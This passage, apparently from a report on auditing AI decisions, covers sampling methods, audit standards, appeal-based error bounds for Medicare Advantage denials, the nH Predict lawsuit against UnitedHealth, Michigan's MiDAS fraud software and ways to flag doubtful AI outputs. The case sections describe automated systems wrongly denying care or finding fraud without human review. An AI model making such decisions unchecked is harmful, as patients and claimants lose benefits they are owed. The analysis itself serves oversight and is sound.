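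A claim of $120,000 would contain two or three selected dollars, so the auditors may have fewer than 1,000 different claims to read. Many auditors therefore start by setting aside and reading every claim above the interval, then recalculate the interval for the rest. If 100 such claims totaled $10 million, the other 900 selections would come from the remaining $40 million, and the interval would fall to $44,444. The auditors would then also read every claim above that figure.

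If all the selected claims are correct, the auditors can apply the rule of three to dollars. The 95% upper bound on overpayments is 3/1,000, or 0.3% of the money, which is $150,000. The auditors can learn little about patients from this bound, because $150,000 could be three large claims or 300 claims of $500. To estimate what share of all claims are wrong, they would also have to correct for large claims' greater chance of selection.

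Monetary unit sampling selects claims in proportion to their expected loss, assuming every dollar is equally likely to be wrong. If the insurer has reason to think some types of claim go wrong more often, it can multiply each claim's amount by its estimated chance of error and sample from the running total of these products.

### Why refused claims disappear

Claim F in the table was refused, so it adds no dollars to the running total and cannot be selected, even if it was a request for $60,000 of surgery that the AI should have approved. Underpayment also reduces a claim's chance of selection, and larger underpayments reduce it more. If the AI wrongly paid $600 on a $60,000 claim, the claim would have a 1.2% chance of selection, whereas the correct payment would have made selection certain.

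Sampling by monetary value is designed to find overstatement. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022), the Irish audit regulator's edition of the international sampling standard ISA 530, states that larger items may contain the greatest potential misstatement "in terms of overstatement". This suits an auditor who suspects a company of exaggerating what customers owe it, but a patient is more likely to worry that the insurer has paid too little.

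*AS 2315*, the sampling standard that the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets for auditors of US public companies, deals with the same problem. It states that auditors cannot detect omitted items by sampling the recorded ones, and need to sample from a source that includes the omissions. For example, they might sample a company's later payments to look for bills left out of its accounts, or its shipping documents to look for unrecorded sales.

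For the insurer, that source is the list of requests. Suppose patients and hospitals requested $80 million in the month and the insurer paid $50 million. With 1,000 selections, sampling by amount requested gives an interval of $80,000. The refused $60,000 operation now has a 75% chance of selection instead of none. If a doctor asks for approval before treatment without giving a price, the insurer can use its normal fee for the service.

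Sampling by the amount requested still doesn't account for clinical harm. A refused request for a $40 inhaler has a 0.05% chance of selection, though going without the inhaler could put a patient with asthma in hospital. The insurer could therefore set a minimum chance of selection for every decision in the top severity tiers, whatever the price. Sampling by amount would also lead to more reviews of hospitals that inflate their requests.

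### Sampling and testing specific items

The PCAOB's auditing standard *AS 1105* lets auditors examine every item, specific items or a sample. Specific items may be all those above a certain amount, or ones that look suspicious, unusual or especially prone to error. Auditors cannot project the results from specific items to the whole population.

A sample, by contrast, must give every item in the population a chance of selection. Under ISA 530, sampling counts as statistical only if the auditor also selects at random and uses probability theory to evaluate the results. Auditors may not project results from specific items to the whole population, for the same reason that the insurer cannot apply its high-risk tier's error rate to the whole month. Ang (2013) notes in *Audit Sampling* that if an auditor picks all sales above S$10,000, the results are no evidence about the remaining sales.

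Examining all the highest-stakes items and sampling the rest work well together. Under AS 2315, auditors examine every item for which they can't justify accepting sampling risk, such as one whose misstatement alone could exceed the tolerable amount. They sample from the remaining items, project the sample's errors to those items only, and add the errors found in the items they examined in full. In the standard's example, an auditor samples 50 of 1,000 items and finds $3,000 of overstatement. The sample is one-twentieth of the items, so the projected overstatement is $60,000.

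IAASA makes the same point about strata. If 20% of the items hold 90% of an account's value, the auditor can sample those items and reach a conclusion about that 90% of the value, but needs other evidence for the remaining 10%. A financial auditor may be content to do little work on the remainder, but in an insurer's records it could be the claims of 80% of the patients.

ISA 530 also has strict rules for selected items that cannot be tested, and an audit of AI outputs could borrow them. If an item's documents are missing and no suitable alternative test exists, the auditor must count the item as an error. The auditor may replace an item only if the test does not apply to it, as with a properly cancelled cheque. Under these rules, the insurer would have to count a decision with a missing file as wrong instead of replacing it with another. The PCAOB is more lenient and lets auditors leave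 a missing item unexamined if counting it as wrong would not change their conclusion.

Under ISA 530, auditors who want to dismiss an error as a one-off must do extra work to establish with a high degree of certainty that it does not represent the rest of the cases. Such errors are expected only in "extremely rare circumstances". AI developers are often tempted to call a strange output a glitch, and it would be reasonable to hold them to the same burden of proof.

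### How audit firms apply the rules

The FRC's 2023 *Thematic Review Audit Sampling* compared the methods of seven large UK audit firms. All seven let their staff pick out key items first and then sample the rest. Thomson Reuters' *Sample and test options*, a help page for audit software, describes a similar split. Auditors must test all significant and unusual items, and the software divides the rest into those with a risk score above zero and those with a score of zero. Auditors can sample either group or choose "No Further Testing". If they choose that for the zero-score group, this step gives them no evidence on whether the scores were right.

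The FRC found that two firms' guidance on key items focused almost entirely on size, while two others gave detailed advice on what else might make an item risky. Auditors rarely recorded why they had picked an item. When they did, they usually cited a threshold, such as everything above 50% of performance materiality (the working limit that auditors set for misstatements), with little or no explanation of the figure. An insurer that reviews every case above $20,000 should be able to explain why errors below that amount matter less.

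Some audit teams also recorded their selection as random when they had picked items by hand without a system, which auditors call haphazard selection. People who pick this way may avoid files that are hard to find or long to read, and the FRC warns that the errors they find are less likely to represent the population. A claims reviewer who scrolls through a queue and opens whichever claims stand out is also selecting haphazardly.

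The FRC based these findings on working papers from only eight inspections and on earlier inspection findings, without direct access to the full audit files. The findings are better evidence that such lapses occur at large firms than of how common they are.

The firms' calculators gave similar sample sizes, from 71 to 79 items, when the FRC entered the same facts into each one. The population was worth £31.5 million, performance materiality was £1.2 million, the risk was at its highest level and there was no evidence from other tests. Performance materiality was 3.8% of the population's value, so the rule of three gives 3 divided by 0.038, or about 79 items.

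The firms generally require 90–95% confidence for significant risks but only 33–50% for low ones. In the FRC's example, 50% confidence would take about 18 items instead of 79, and a misstatement of £1.2 million would then have an even chance of going unnoticed. This lower confidence may be enough if the auditors have good reasons for the low rating, but an insurer should test its risk tiers before it reads fewer cases on the same basis.

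### Social Security's review of disability awards

The US Social Security Administration (SSA) runs a very large review of disability benefit awards, using a predictive model to select from the decisions most likely to be incorrect (*Types of Federal Quality Reviews*, 2026). State agencies decide most disability claims, and federal reviewers must by law check at least half of the awards, known as allowances. The model selects decisions for review but does not make them. The checks take place before an award takes effect, so they are a form of prior approval, but the selection raises the same statistical questions as in a retrospective audit.

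SSA's *Annual Report on Social Security Pre-effectuation Reviews of Favorable State Disability Determinations* gives the results for the 2024 fiscal year. The table separates disability insurance, for people with a work record, from Supplemental Security Income (SSI), for people with little income. The first column includes people who claimed both.

| | Disability insurance | SSI only | All |
|---|---|---|---|
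| Allowances | 519,615 | 171,558 | 691,173 |
| Reviewed | 265,611 (51.1%) | 88,885 (51.8%) | 354,496 (51.3%) |
| Returned to the state, as a share of those reviewed | 11,656 (4.4%) | 2,960 (3.3%) | 14,616 (4.1%) |
| Expected to become denials | 4,652 (1.8%) | 1,055 (1.2%) | 5,707 (1.6%) |
| Estimated savings per $1 spent | $14.00 | $3.30 | $12.50 |

The savings also include those from 3,675 reviews of people already receiving benefits. Altogether, SSA spent $74 million and expects to save $919 million over the claimants' lifetimes. It expects appeals to undo more than four in ten of the reversals, so a reviewer's finding that an award was wrong is not always final.

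Results from selected cases can easily turn into a claim about all cases, as they do in SSA's own summary. It reports that reviewers found no deficiency in 98.3% of "all" favourable state decisions on disability insurance. But the reviewers read only about half of those decisions, and a model had chosen most of the ones they read for their risk. The figure also conflicts with the 4.4% of allowances that SSA returned as deficient. It matches the share of reviewed decisions whose outcome SSA expects to stay the same, which includes some deficient decisions.

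If the model works, the 336,677 allowances that nobody reviewed probably have a lower error rate than the reviewed ones. At the reviewed cases' rate of 4.1%, reviewers would have returned about 13,900 of them, but the review cannot show how much lower the true number is. SSA therefore runs a separate quality assurance review to measure how accurate each state's decisions are. That measurement needs randomly selected cases, like those in the IRS's research audits.

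The law, rather than expected loss, determines how SSA divides its reviews. SSA reviews about half of the cases in each programme, although the table shows that a dollar spent reviewing disability insurance cases saves about four times as much as one spent reviewing SSI cases. These are average savings, and the next case in either programme might save less, so the gap doesn't prove that SSA should move all its reviewers. *SSA Could Increase Savings by Refining Its Selection of Cases* (US Government Accountability Office, 2016) examined a different programme, which checks whether people already on benefits are still disabled. It compared average lifetime savings per review across groups of beneficiaries and concluded that SSA could save more by choosing cases differently.

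A review of allowances cannot find a disabled person whose claim the state wrongly refused. The $919 million measures only money that SSA would otherwise have paid out, much as a sample of paid claims shows the insurer only the errors that cost it money. SSA's *Annual Data for Disability Denial Reviews* describes a second review, for refusals, which uses a statistical model to identify medical denials that match the profile of highly error-prone cases. The agency has published national results for each year since 2013.

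The law sets a minimum for reviews of allowances, while reviews of denials are discretionary. States must correct the deficiencies that reviewers find in the denials, but SSA does not count them against a state's accuracy score. This is a sensible way to use a targeted sample, since reviewers chose those denials because they looked wrong. The quality assurance review measures how often states wrongly deny claims overall.

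## Choosing cases that someone disputed

An insurer can also audit the decisions that people object to. For example, a patient may appeal a refusal, a doctor may complain that the insurer ignored a test result, or a claims handler may override the AI's recommendation. Each dispute sends a case to a reviewer, so nobody has to rank the cases or draw them at random. Disputes are often the only evidence about an AI system that outsiders can see, which is partly why people quote the results of appeals as error rates.

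### How a dispute selects a case

A wrong decision leads to an appeal only if it harms someone who notices the mistake, knows how to object and thinks objecting is worth the trouble. Suppose 10,000 of the insurer's 100,000 monthly decisions are refusals, and 600 of the month's 1,040 errors are among them. The other 440 errors are wrong approvals, which patients have no reason to appeal.

Of the 600 patients wrongly refused, perhaps 450 suspect a mistake, while the rest believe the letter. Perhaps 300 of the 450 know they can appeal, and 60 of them do. The others pay for the treatment themselves, go without it or are too ill to deal with the forms. Another 40 patients appeal refusals that were correct.

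Reviewers who read these 100 appeals will find 60 errors. They would expect to find 8 in 100 random decisions from the high-risk tier, and about one in 100 random decisions from the whole month. Appeals are an efficient way to find errors, but reviewers who read only appeals will miss the month's other 980 errors. The 60% error rate among appealed refusals is also ten times the 6% rate among all refusals.

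The number of successful appeals also depends on how easy it is to appeal. If the insurer printed the appeal instructions at the top of its letters and twice as many wrongly refused patients appealed, reviewers would find 120 errors instead of 60, even though the AI had not changed. An insurer could make its AI look more accurate by making appeals harder.

Some errors are almost impossible for the affected person to dispute. If an AI misses a tumour on a scan, the patient is told the scan is clear and has little reason to question it. The same problem arises when a summary leaves out an allergy and neither the doctor nor the patient sees the original note.

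Staff overrides have similar gaps. An employee will override an output only if they read it closely enough to disagree, have the time and authority to change it, and expect no trouble for doing so. If managers penalise staff for departing from the AI's recommendations, the log will contain few overrides, which could look like evidence that the AI is accurate. Staff also override correct outputs, for instance to make an exception for a patient in hardship, so auditors need the reason for each change.

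### What disputes can reveal

People who object often have information that the insurer's log lacks. A patient knows whether she has already tried the cheaper drug, and her doctor may have a letter that never reached the insurer.

The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) describes an insurer that refused to pay for a 74-year-old man's radiation therapy because it had no prior authorisation (advance approval) on file. The clinic disputed the refusal and sent a screenshot of the approval. The insurer then found that its software had misread the dates the approval covered, and corrected both the software and the claim. Testers are unlikely to look for a fault like this unless they already suspect it.

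A dispute can therefore lead auditors to other cases with the same fault. The insurer could search its log for every approval with a similar date range, including approvals for patients who never complained. The number of disputes about a fault is a poor guide to how many people it affects, since a fault that mostly affects people who rarely appeal may produce only one or two disputes.

Random selection can uncover such faults too. In another case in the inspector general's study, an insurer found a routing error only because the investigators asked for the file. The insurer reported that the same error might have affected 163 other payment requests.

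Disputes also tend to arrive late. One insurer refused a CT scan for a woman with cancer of the womb and approved it on appeal five weeks later. Physicians working for the inspector general judged that the original request already contained enough evidence.

### What appeals show about insurance denials

Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that provide the benefits of Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. They require prior authorisation for many costly services, and they report their denials and appeals to the federal Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS). The health policy organisation KFF analyses these reports. The figures include denials made with and without AI, so they do not measure the accuracy of any AI system.

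According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests that year. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of those they reconsidered. These reversals don't show that about four in five of all denials were wrong, because the unappealed denials may not have been wrong as often.

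To see what the figures establish without that assumption, treat every reversal as an error and every denial upheld on appeal as correct. The 4.1 million denials then fall into three groups:

- Insurers reversed about 380,000 on appeal (11.5% × 80.7% = 9.3% of all denials).
- They upheld about 90,000 on appeal (11.5% × 19.3% = 2.2%).
- Nobody appealed about 3.6 million (88.5%).

If q is the share of unappealed denials that were wrong, then:

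share of all denials that were wrong = 9.3% + 88.5% × q

The appeal figures contain no information about q, the share of unappealed denials that were wrong. The total share of denials that were wrong could therefore be anywhere from 9.3%, if every unappealed denial was correct, to 97.8%, if every one was wrong. The upper figure excludes only the 2.2% of denials that insurers upheld on appeal. The table shows some values between these extremes.

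| Unappealed denials that were wrong | All denials that were wrong | Number of wrong denials |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.3% | 0.4 million |
| 10% | 18.1% | 0.7 million |
| 50% | 53.5% | 2.2 million |
| 80.7% | 80.7% | 3.3 million |
| 100% | 97.8% | 4.0 million |

The bounds are 88.5 percentage points apart, which is exactly the share of denials that nobody appealed. This gap does not come from sampling error, so ten more years of the same data would not shrink it. A confidence interval based on the roughly 470,000 appeals would be very narrow, but it would describe only the appealed denials.

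The range narrows if we assume that people appeal mainly when they have a good case. Unappealed denials should then be wrong no more often than appealed ones, which lowers the upper bound to 80.7%. This assumption seems reasonable, but it could fail if the sickest patients have the strongest cases and the least energy to pursue them. A hospital with staff who handle appeals may also contest weak cases that a patient acting alone would drop.

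Reading a random sample of the unappealed denials would narrow the range much more. If auditors read 300 and found 30 wrong, the 95% confidence interval for q would be about 7% to 14%. That would put the share of all denials that were wrong between about 15% and 22%, reducing the range from 88.5 points to about 6.

### Comparing appeal results

The lower bound tends to rise when more people appeal. KFF reports that 7.5% of denials led to appeals in 2019 and that insurers reversed more than eight in ten of those, so at least 6% of that year's denials were reversed. That share rose to 9.3% by 2024, mostly because people appealed more often, and the rise does not show that insurers had become less accurate.

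Comparisons between insurers have the same weakness. In 2024, members of Kaiser Foundation Health Plan appealed 1.6% of denials, and the insurer reversed 51% of those. Its lower bound is only 0.8%, compared with 9.3% nationally, but its upper bound is 99.2%. Kaiser's denials may be better, or its doctors may have less reason to appeal because Kaiser generally runs its own hospitals and works with an affiliated medical group, and the appeal figures are compatible with either explanation.

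Reversals also measure error imperfectly. As KFF notes, an insurer may reverse a denial because the original request lacked a document that the doctor later supplied. The AI or employee that refused that request may have applied the rules correctly. If auditors do not count such reversals as errors, the lower bound falls below 9.3%. Some upheld denials may also be wrong, since the insurer itself decides the first appeal, and that possibility raises the upper bound towards 100%.

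KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives a lower reversal rate of 67% for appealed Medicare Advantage denials in 2025. This figure covers only six large insurers, with 69% of enrolment, and leaves out urgent requests, so the drop from 80.7% does not show that initial decisions improved.

KFF also weighted the 2025 figure by each insurer's enrolment, whereas the 2024 figure is a share of all appeals. This weighting gives an insurer with many members and few appeals more influence than it would have in a count of appeals. Kaiser, one of the six insurers, reversed only 40% of appealed denials in 2025. If its members still appealed as rarely as in 2024, the weighting alone would have lowered the average.

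The bounds cannot be calculated for 2025, because the new rules require insurers to publish percentages but not the number of appeals. An insurer that reports reversing 0% of appealed denials may have upheld every one or received no appeals.

The reversal rate also depends on who hears the next appeal. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. This may encourage insurers to consider the first appeal more carefully. Cases are not forwarded automatically in Medicaid managed care, which covers people with low incomes, or in marketplace plans, which people buy for themselves. In 2025, insurers reversed 47% of appealed denials in Medicaid managed care and 43% in marketplace plans.

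### A random sample of denials

The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services asked 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers for a list of every denial they had issued in the first week of June 2019. Investigators then drew a stratified random sample of 250 prior-authorisation denials, whether or not anyone had appealed them, which gave them evidence that appeals cannot provide. They excluded three cases that fell outside the study, such as requests for extra benefits that traditional Medicare does not offer.

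The investigators grouped the insurers into three strata by number of denials and sampled a smaller share of denials from the larger insurers, to avoid burdening them with requests for files. Each of the 50 denials sampled from the two largest insurers therefore represented about 104 denials, and each of the 120 from the nine smallest represented about 21. They used these weights to estimate the rate for all 15 insurers.

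Coding specialists compared each request with Medicare's coverage rules and passed it to a physician if the answer depended on medical need. One physician could rule a service unnecessary, but a panel of three had to agree before the study counted it as necessary. This probably made the estimate lower than if one physician could have decided either way.

The HHS Office of Inspector General estimated that 13.3% of the denied requests (95% confidence interval 8.9% to 19.3%) met Medicare's coverage rules, or about 1,631 of the week's 12,273 eligible denials. In many of these cases, the insurer had applied its own requirement, such as an X-ray before an MRI. In others, it had asked for documents that it already had or did not need.

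Within three months, insurers had reversed only about 343 of the 1,631, mostly after appeals. An audit that read only reversed denials would have missed nearly four-fifths of the cases that met the rules. In the sample, insurers had reversed every one of these denials that someone appealed, but most of the improperly refused patients had not appealed.

The three-month limit leaves out later reversals, and the figure of 343 is uncertain. The interval for reversed denials of requests that met the rules runs from 1.4% to 5.7% of all denials. KFF's data imply that insurers reversed at least 6% of all denials made in 2019, which is above that range. The two studies cover different insurers and periods, but the gap suggests that some successful appeals concerned requests that did not meet the rules when the insurer first saw them.

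The 13.3% falls within the bounds of 9.3% and 97.8% for 2024, but it does not show where in that range the 2024 figure lay. The sample covers one week, five years earlier, at 15 insurers. A federal rule has since tightened the criteria that Medicare Advantage plans may use, starting with the 2024 plan year. "Wrong denial" also means something different in each study. The investigators checked whether the original request met Medicare's rules, while the appeal figures show whether the insurer later reversed the denial, perhaps after seeing new evidence.

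Even the investigators' standard was open to dispute, because CMS guidance was too vague for them to say whether the agency would have allowed some of the denials. CMS told them that insurers could add clinical criteria that did not contradict Medicare's rules. CMS audits insurers' denials every year, but at the time of the study it did not calculate a rate of inappropriate denials from the cases it reviewed.

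### The alleged 90% error rate of nH Predict

The plaintiffs in a lawsuit against UnitedHealth Group, a Medicare Advantage insurer, treat the results of appeals as an error rate for an AI tool. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth runs the tool, nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient will need to stay in a skilled nursing facility after leaving hospital. The plaintiffs allege that the insurer used nH Predict's forecasts in place of doctors' judgement to cut off payment, despite knowing that the tool had a "90% error rate".

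*Class Action Complaint* (2023) alleges that more than 90% of denials are reversed, either in the insurer's own appeal process or by a federal administrative law judge. The plaintiffs allege this "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for something a party believes but cannot yet prove. They also allege that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, and that the insurer relies on the rest to give up.

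Both figures can be true only if the 90% refers to appealed denials. If people appeal 0.2% of denials, the insurer cannot reverse more than 0.2% of all denials on appeal. If 90% of those appeals succeed, the share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%. The allegation that almost nobody appeals may help the plaintiffs explain why the insurer would tolerate bad decisions, but it removes nearly all the support for a 90% error rate.

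The 0.2% comes from Affordable Care Act (ACA) marketplace plans, not Medicare Advantage. The complaint's footnote cites KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2021*, which covers insurance that people buy on the federal website HealthCare.gov. According to AIS Health's *ACA Marketplace Plans Deny Over 16% of In-Network Claims in 2021* (2023), customers appealed 90,599 of more than 48 million denied claims, or just under 0.2%. This is a share of claims rather than policyholders, and one person may have several denied claims. Insurers upheld 59% of the appealed denials, so they reversed about 41% in this market, less than half the alleged 90%.

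Appeals are much more common for prior-authorisation denials in Medicare Advantage, where KFF put the appeal rate at 7.5% for 2019 and 11.5% for 2024. Even at 11.5%, if 90% of appeals succeeded, the share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from about 10% to 99%. Neither KFF figure is specific to decisions to end a nursing stay already under way, which go through a separate appeal process. The appeal rate for patients whose stays nH Predict assessed is not public.

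Measuring error by reversals also misses wrong denials that are upheld on appeal. Gene Lokken, the first named plaintiff, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. The plaintiffs say that UnitedHealth stopped paying for his nursing care after about 20 days, while he was still learning to balance again, and then rejected his appeal. His denial would count as correct by this measure, although his family believes it was wrong and is suing.

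nH Predict also makes forecasts for patients whose care the insurer continues to cover. Those forecasts belong in the denominator of the tool's error rate, so an error rate for denials alone would still not be an error rate for the tool. For comparison, UnitedHealth denied 12.8% of all Medicare Advantage prior-authorisation requests in 2024. If 90% of those denials had been wrong, wrong denials would have made up 11.5% of its decisions, before counting any wrong approvals.

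The plaintiffs have a reason for relying on appeals, since they say naviHealth staff refused to show patients and doctors the tool's reports because the information was proprietary. *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) adds that insurers reverse more than 80% of prior-authorisation denials on appeal. The inspector general's study supports the plaintiffs' general concern by showing that wrongful denials occur across the market and that most go uncorrected for at least three months. However, its estimate of the share of all denials that were wrongful is far below 90%.

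### The insurer's reply and the state of the case

UnitedHealth Group denies both the 90% and the 0.2% allegations. In its *Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2025), the company argues that the reversal figure appears to come from data on the whole Medicare Advantage market and denies that the 80% figure is true of its own prior-authorisation denials.

The company's main reply is that nH Predict does not deny care. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, can approve a stay but not refuse one. They send doubtful cases to about 122 physicians, who decide each one under Medicare's criteria without relying on the tool. If this is right, a reversed denial shows that a physician made a mistake or that new evidence arrived, and does not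 measure the tool's accuracy.

The tool could still influence which patients lose coverage. UnitedHealth acknowledges that coordinators use the tool's forecasts to help decide when to review a stay, though it says the coordinators make the final choice. A forecast that is too short could lead to an earlier review. The plaintiffs also allege that managers set targets to keep stays within 1% of the forecast and disciplined staff who departed from it, which the company denies. If the allegation is true, a low number of staff overrides would not be evidence that the forecasts were accurate.

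Auditors could test nH Predict directly by drawing patients at random from everyone it assessed and asking physicians who had not seen the forecasts how long each patient needed skilled care. To find out whether the tool affected denials, they would also have to compare similar patients with different forecasts. Appeal records alone are not enough for either purpose.

The court may never have to decide the tool's error rate. In February 2025, the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. Two contract claims remain, and they depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. Replacing the physicians with a tool could break that promise even if the tool made no errors.

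The *Order* (2026) issued in March by the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on the purpose, design and oversight of nH Predict, but not its source code or data. It leaves open whether the tool makes coverage decisions. The order also cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after hospital stays more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and the tool. That increase is a good reason to examine the denials, though it could mean more wrong refusals, fewer wrong approvals or both.

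UnitedHealth has also offered the plaintiffs a sample of records from the proposed class, the group of patients on whose behalf they want to sue. A random sample that included patients who never appealed could show much more about the denials than the reversal figures do. In August the two sides were still arguing over whether the company could add a late defence (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave*, 2026). Under *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026), the plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to certify the class, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

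### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment system is an older case in which disputes led officials to review decisions that nobody had contested. In October 2013, the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using software called MiDAS to look for fraud. The software compared claimants' records with their employers' and sent questionnaires about any mismatch. If a claimant did not reply in time, the software could issue a finding of fraud without human review. The agency then demanded repayment plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and seized wages and tax refunds to collect.

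Many claimants could not have appealed in time. The agency often sent its notices to online accounts that people had stopped checking once their benefits ended, so some first learned of the accusation when the state took their tax refund. By then, the appeal deadline had usually passed. An audit of appeals alone would have left out these people, who were among those the system had harmed most.

Other claimants did appeal, and some sued in federal court in 2015. The agency stopped issuing fully automated findings that year. It also reviewed about 22,000 earlier automated fraud findings, including those against people who had never appealed, and reversed about 93% of them. Unlike the 90% alleged for nH Predict, this figure does not depend on who chose to appeal.

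The 93% applies only to the findings in that first review. The agency later reported that it had reversed 85% of about 40,000 findings that the software had made alone. It also reversed 44% of roughly 22,600 findings that involved staff, so human involvement had not made the decisions reliable. All three figures are shares of fraud findings, not of all the unemployment claims the software handled, and the reviews could not show how often the software had missed real fraud.

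## Choosing unusual cases and checking the ones no rule flagged

Auditing disputed cases relies on someone noticing a mistake. Auditors can also have software score every output in the log for how odd or doubtful it looks, then read those that score above a threshold. This can find wrong decisions that no patient questioned. But the scores measure oddity or doubt rather than error, so this method tends to miss mistakes in cases that look ordinary.

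### Distance from past cases

To measure how unusual a case is, auditors first describe it in numbers. The insurer might use the patient's age, the amount requested and the count of earlier claims. For each number, the auditors take the difference from the average of past cases and divide it by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely past cases vary. If the numbers are unrelated, the squares of these differences (z) add up to a single distance:

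T² = z₁² + z₂² + z₃²

The average score is about 3, and a claim two standard deviations from the average on all three numbers scores 12. The general form, Hotelling's T², also corrects for numbers that rise and fall together, as age and past claims usually do.

Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, used this measure on chest X-rays. They tested a monitoring platform at two hospital trusts in Britain's National Health Service, with two commercial AI products for detecting abnormalities. At one trust, they used an image model to turn each of 898 scans into a long list of numbers, which they condensed to 27. They then drew 1,000 random resamples of the scans and, in each resample, found the distance that 10% of scans exceeded. They set the threshold at the 95th percentile of those 1,000 distances, which was 53.3, and 78 scans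 (8.7%) lay beyond it.

A threshold set this way flags a little under a tenth of the scans, whatever their quality. It would still flag the most unusual scans for review if every scan were perfect. If a third of the scans were badly taken, it would miss most of them.

Luis and colleagues report that 90% of the flagged scans had real image problems, such as poor positioning, an implant or an artefact, although their breakdown of the causes uses a total of 66 scans instead of 78. They did not check whether the AI had misread these scans, so the 90% is not the AI's error rate.

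The distance depends on the input, not on the AI's answer. A small tumour on a well-taken scan hardly changes the distance. Whatever was common in the past also counts as normal, so if the insurer's AI has been misreading one hospital's forms for years, claims on those forms will be close to the average.

### Low confidence

Many AI systems give a probability with each answer, and auditors can read every case where that probability falls below a threshold, such as 90%. This works best when the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that answers given with 95% confidence are right 95% of the time.

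Even when confidence scores are calibrated, many errors fall above the threshold because most answers have high confidence. Suppose the insurer's AI is perfectly calibrated. Its 10,000 least confident decisions have an average confidence of 95%, so 500 are wrong. The other 90,000 average 99.4%, so 540 are wrong. Reviewers would need ten months to read the 10,000 decisions and would still miss more than half of one month's errors.

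In practice the scores are often worse than this, because whatever made the model wrong can also make it confident. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2017) studied these confident errors, called unknown unknowns, in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*. They give the example of an image classifier trained on pictures of black dogs, white cats and brown cats. Colour alone separates the two animals in those pictures, so the classifier may learn to rely on it and confidently label a white dog a cat. Similarly, if nearly every request for a repeat scan in an insurer's training records was a duplicate, its AI could confidently refuse a second scan to a patient with a fast-growing tumour.

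Lakkaraju and colleagues assume that errors a model makes with high confidence cluster, because a gap in the training data affects all the cases that fall into it. Their method sorts the cases where the model was confident into groups with similar features, and a person checks a few from each. It then moves more of the checking to groups where errors turn up, while still sampling the others. Auditors could use this to find confident errors by reading fewer cases than they would in a random draw. But, as with other risk-based samples, the error rate among the checked cases would overstate the rate among the rest.

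The simplest way to measure a language model's confidence is to ask it how sure it is. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, found that models mostly gave figures between 80% and 100%, which overstated their accuracy. Those models are several generations old, so the finding may not hold for current ones. If nearly every answer scores 90% or 95%, a threshold of 90% does little to separate them.

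Another measure is how much the answer changes when auditors put the same question several times. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) developed a version of this in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. Software groups the answers by meaning and finds the share pᵢ that falls into each group:

entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

If the insurer's AI approves a request in five runs and refuses it in five, the entropy is 0.69. With nine refusals and one approval it is 0.33, and with ten refusals it is zero. Auditors would set a threshold and read the cases above it.

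Farquhar and colleagues designed the measure for arbitrary errors, which vary from one attempt to the next. They exclude errors that a model repeats because its training data were false or its reasoning fails systematically. If the insurer's AI misreads an expiry date the same way in all ten attempts, the entropy is zero, so nobody reads the case.

### Disagreement between two models

Auditors can also run a second model on the same cases and read those where the two models' answers differ, or where their scores differ by more than a set amount. Chow and colleagues describe a proposal for radiology, called predictive divergence, that compares the model in use with two similar ones.

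The method depends on the models making different mistakes. Suppose the insurer's second model also gets 1,040 of the 100,000 decisions wrong, and every decision is a plain yes or no, so two wrong answers always match. If the mistakes were unrelated, both models would be wrong on only about 11 decisions, and reviewers would find nearly all of the first model's errors by reading about 2,060 disagreements. If the models instead shared half their mistakes, there would be 1,040 disagreements, and reviewers who read only those would miss 520 of the first model's errors.

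Models trained on similar data are likely to share many mistakes, and two versions of the same model probably share most of them. A low rate of disagreement can therefore mean either that both models are accurate or that they make the same mistakes.

### Flags from an automated screen

An automated screen checks each record for listed warning signs, such as a dose above the usual maximum or a refusal letter that cites no policy clause. One sign may be enough to trigger a review, or the insurer may require two or three. An AI grader could also score every output from 1 to 10, and the insurer would read everything below 4.

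A list of warning signs covers only the faults that someone thought of in advance. Software at one of the Medicare Advantage insurers misread the dates on an approval. A rule comparing the dates would have caught the fault, but few people would have written one before they knew of the problem.

An AI grader can flag faults that nobody listed, but it makes mistakes. It usually works from the same record as the AI it is checking, so it can miss whatever the record leaves out.

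### Scans where the AI and the radiologist disagree

In radiology, the second opinion usually comes from the radiologist's report. Chow and colleagues interviewed radiologists, who mostly compared their reports with the AI's results by hand. Some departments also asked users to record discrepancies for a committee or the supplier to discuss. Software can automate the comparison by extracting the diagnosis from a written report, but the interviewees were unsure how reliable this software was.

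The researchers picked radiologists who had experience with AI or an interest in it, so ordinary departments may well do less. Chow and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which 58.4% of 185 respondents did not compare the AI's diagnostic accuracy with the radiologist's.

When a department does compare them, its reviewers can save time by reading only the scans where the two disagree. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 chest scans, and 200 of them show a lung nodule that needs follow-up:

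| Scans with a nodule | Radiologist reports it | Radiologist misses it |
|---|---|---|
| AI finds it | 150 | 20 |
| AI misses it | 15 | 15 |

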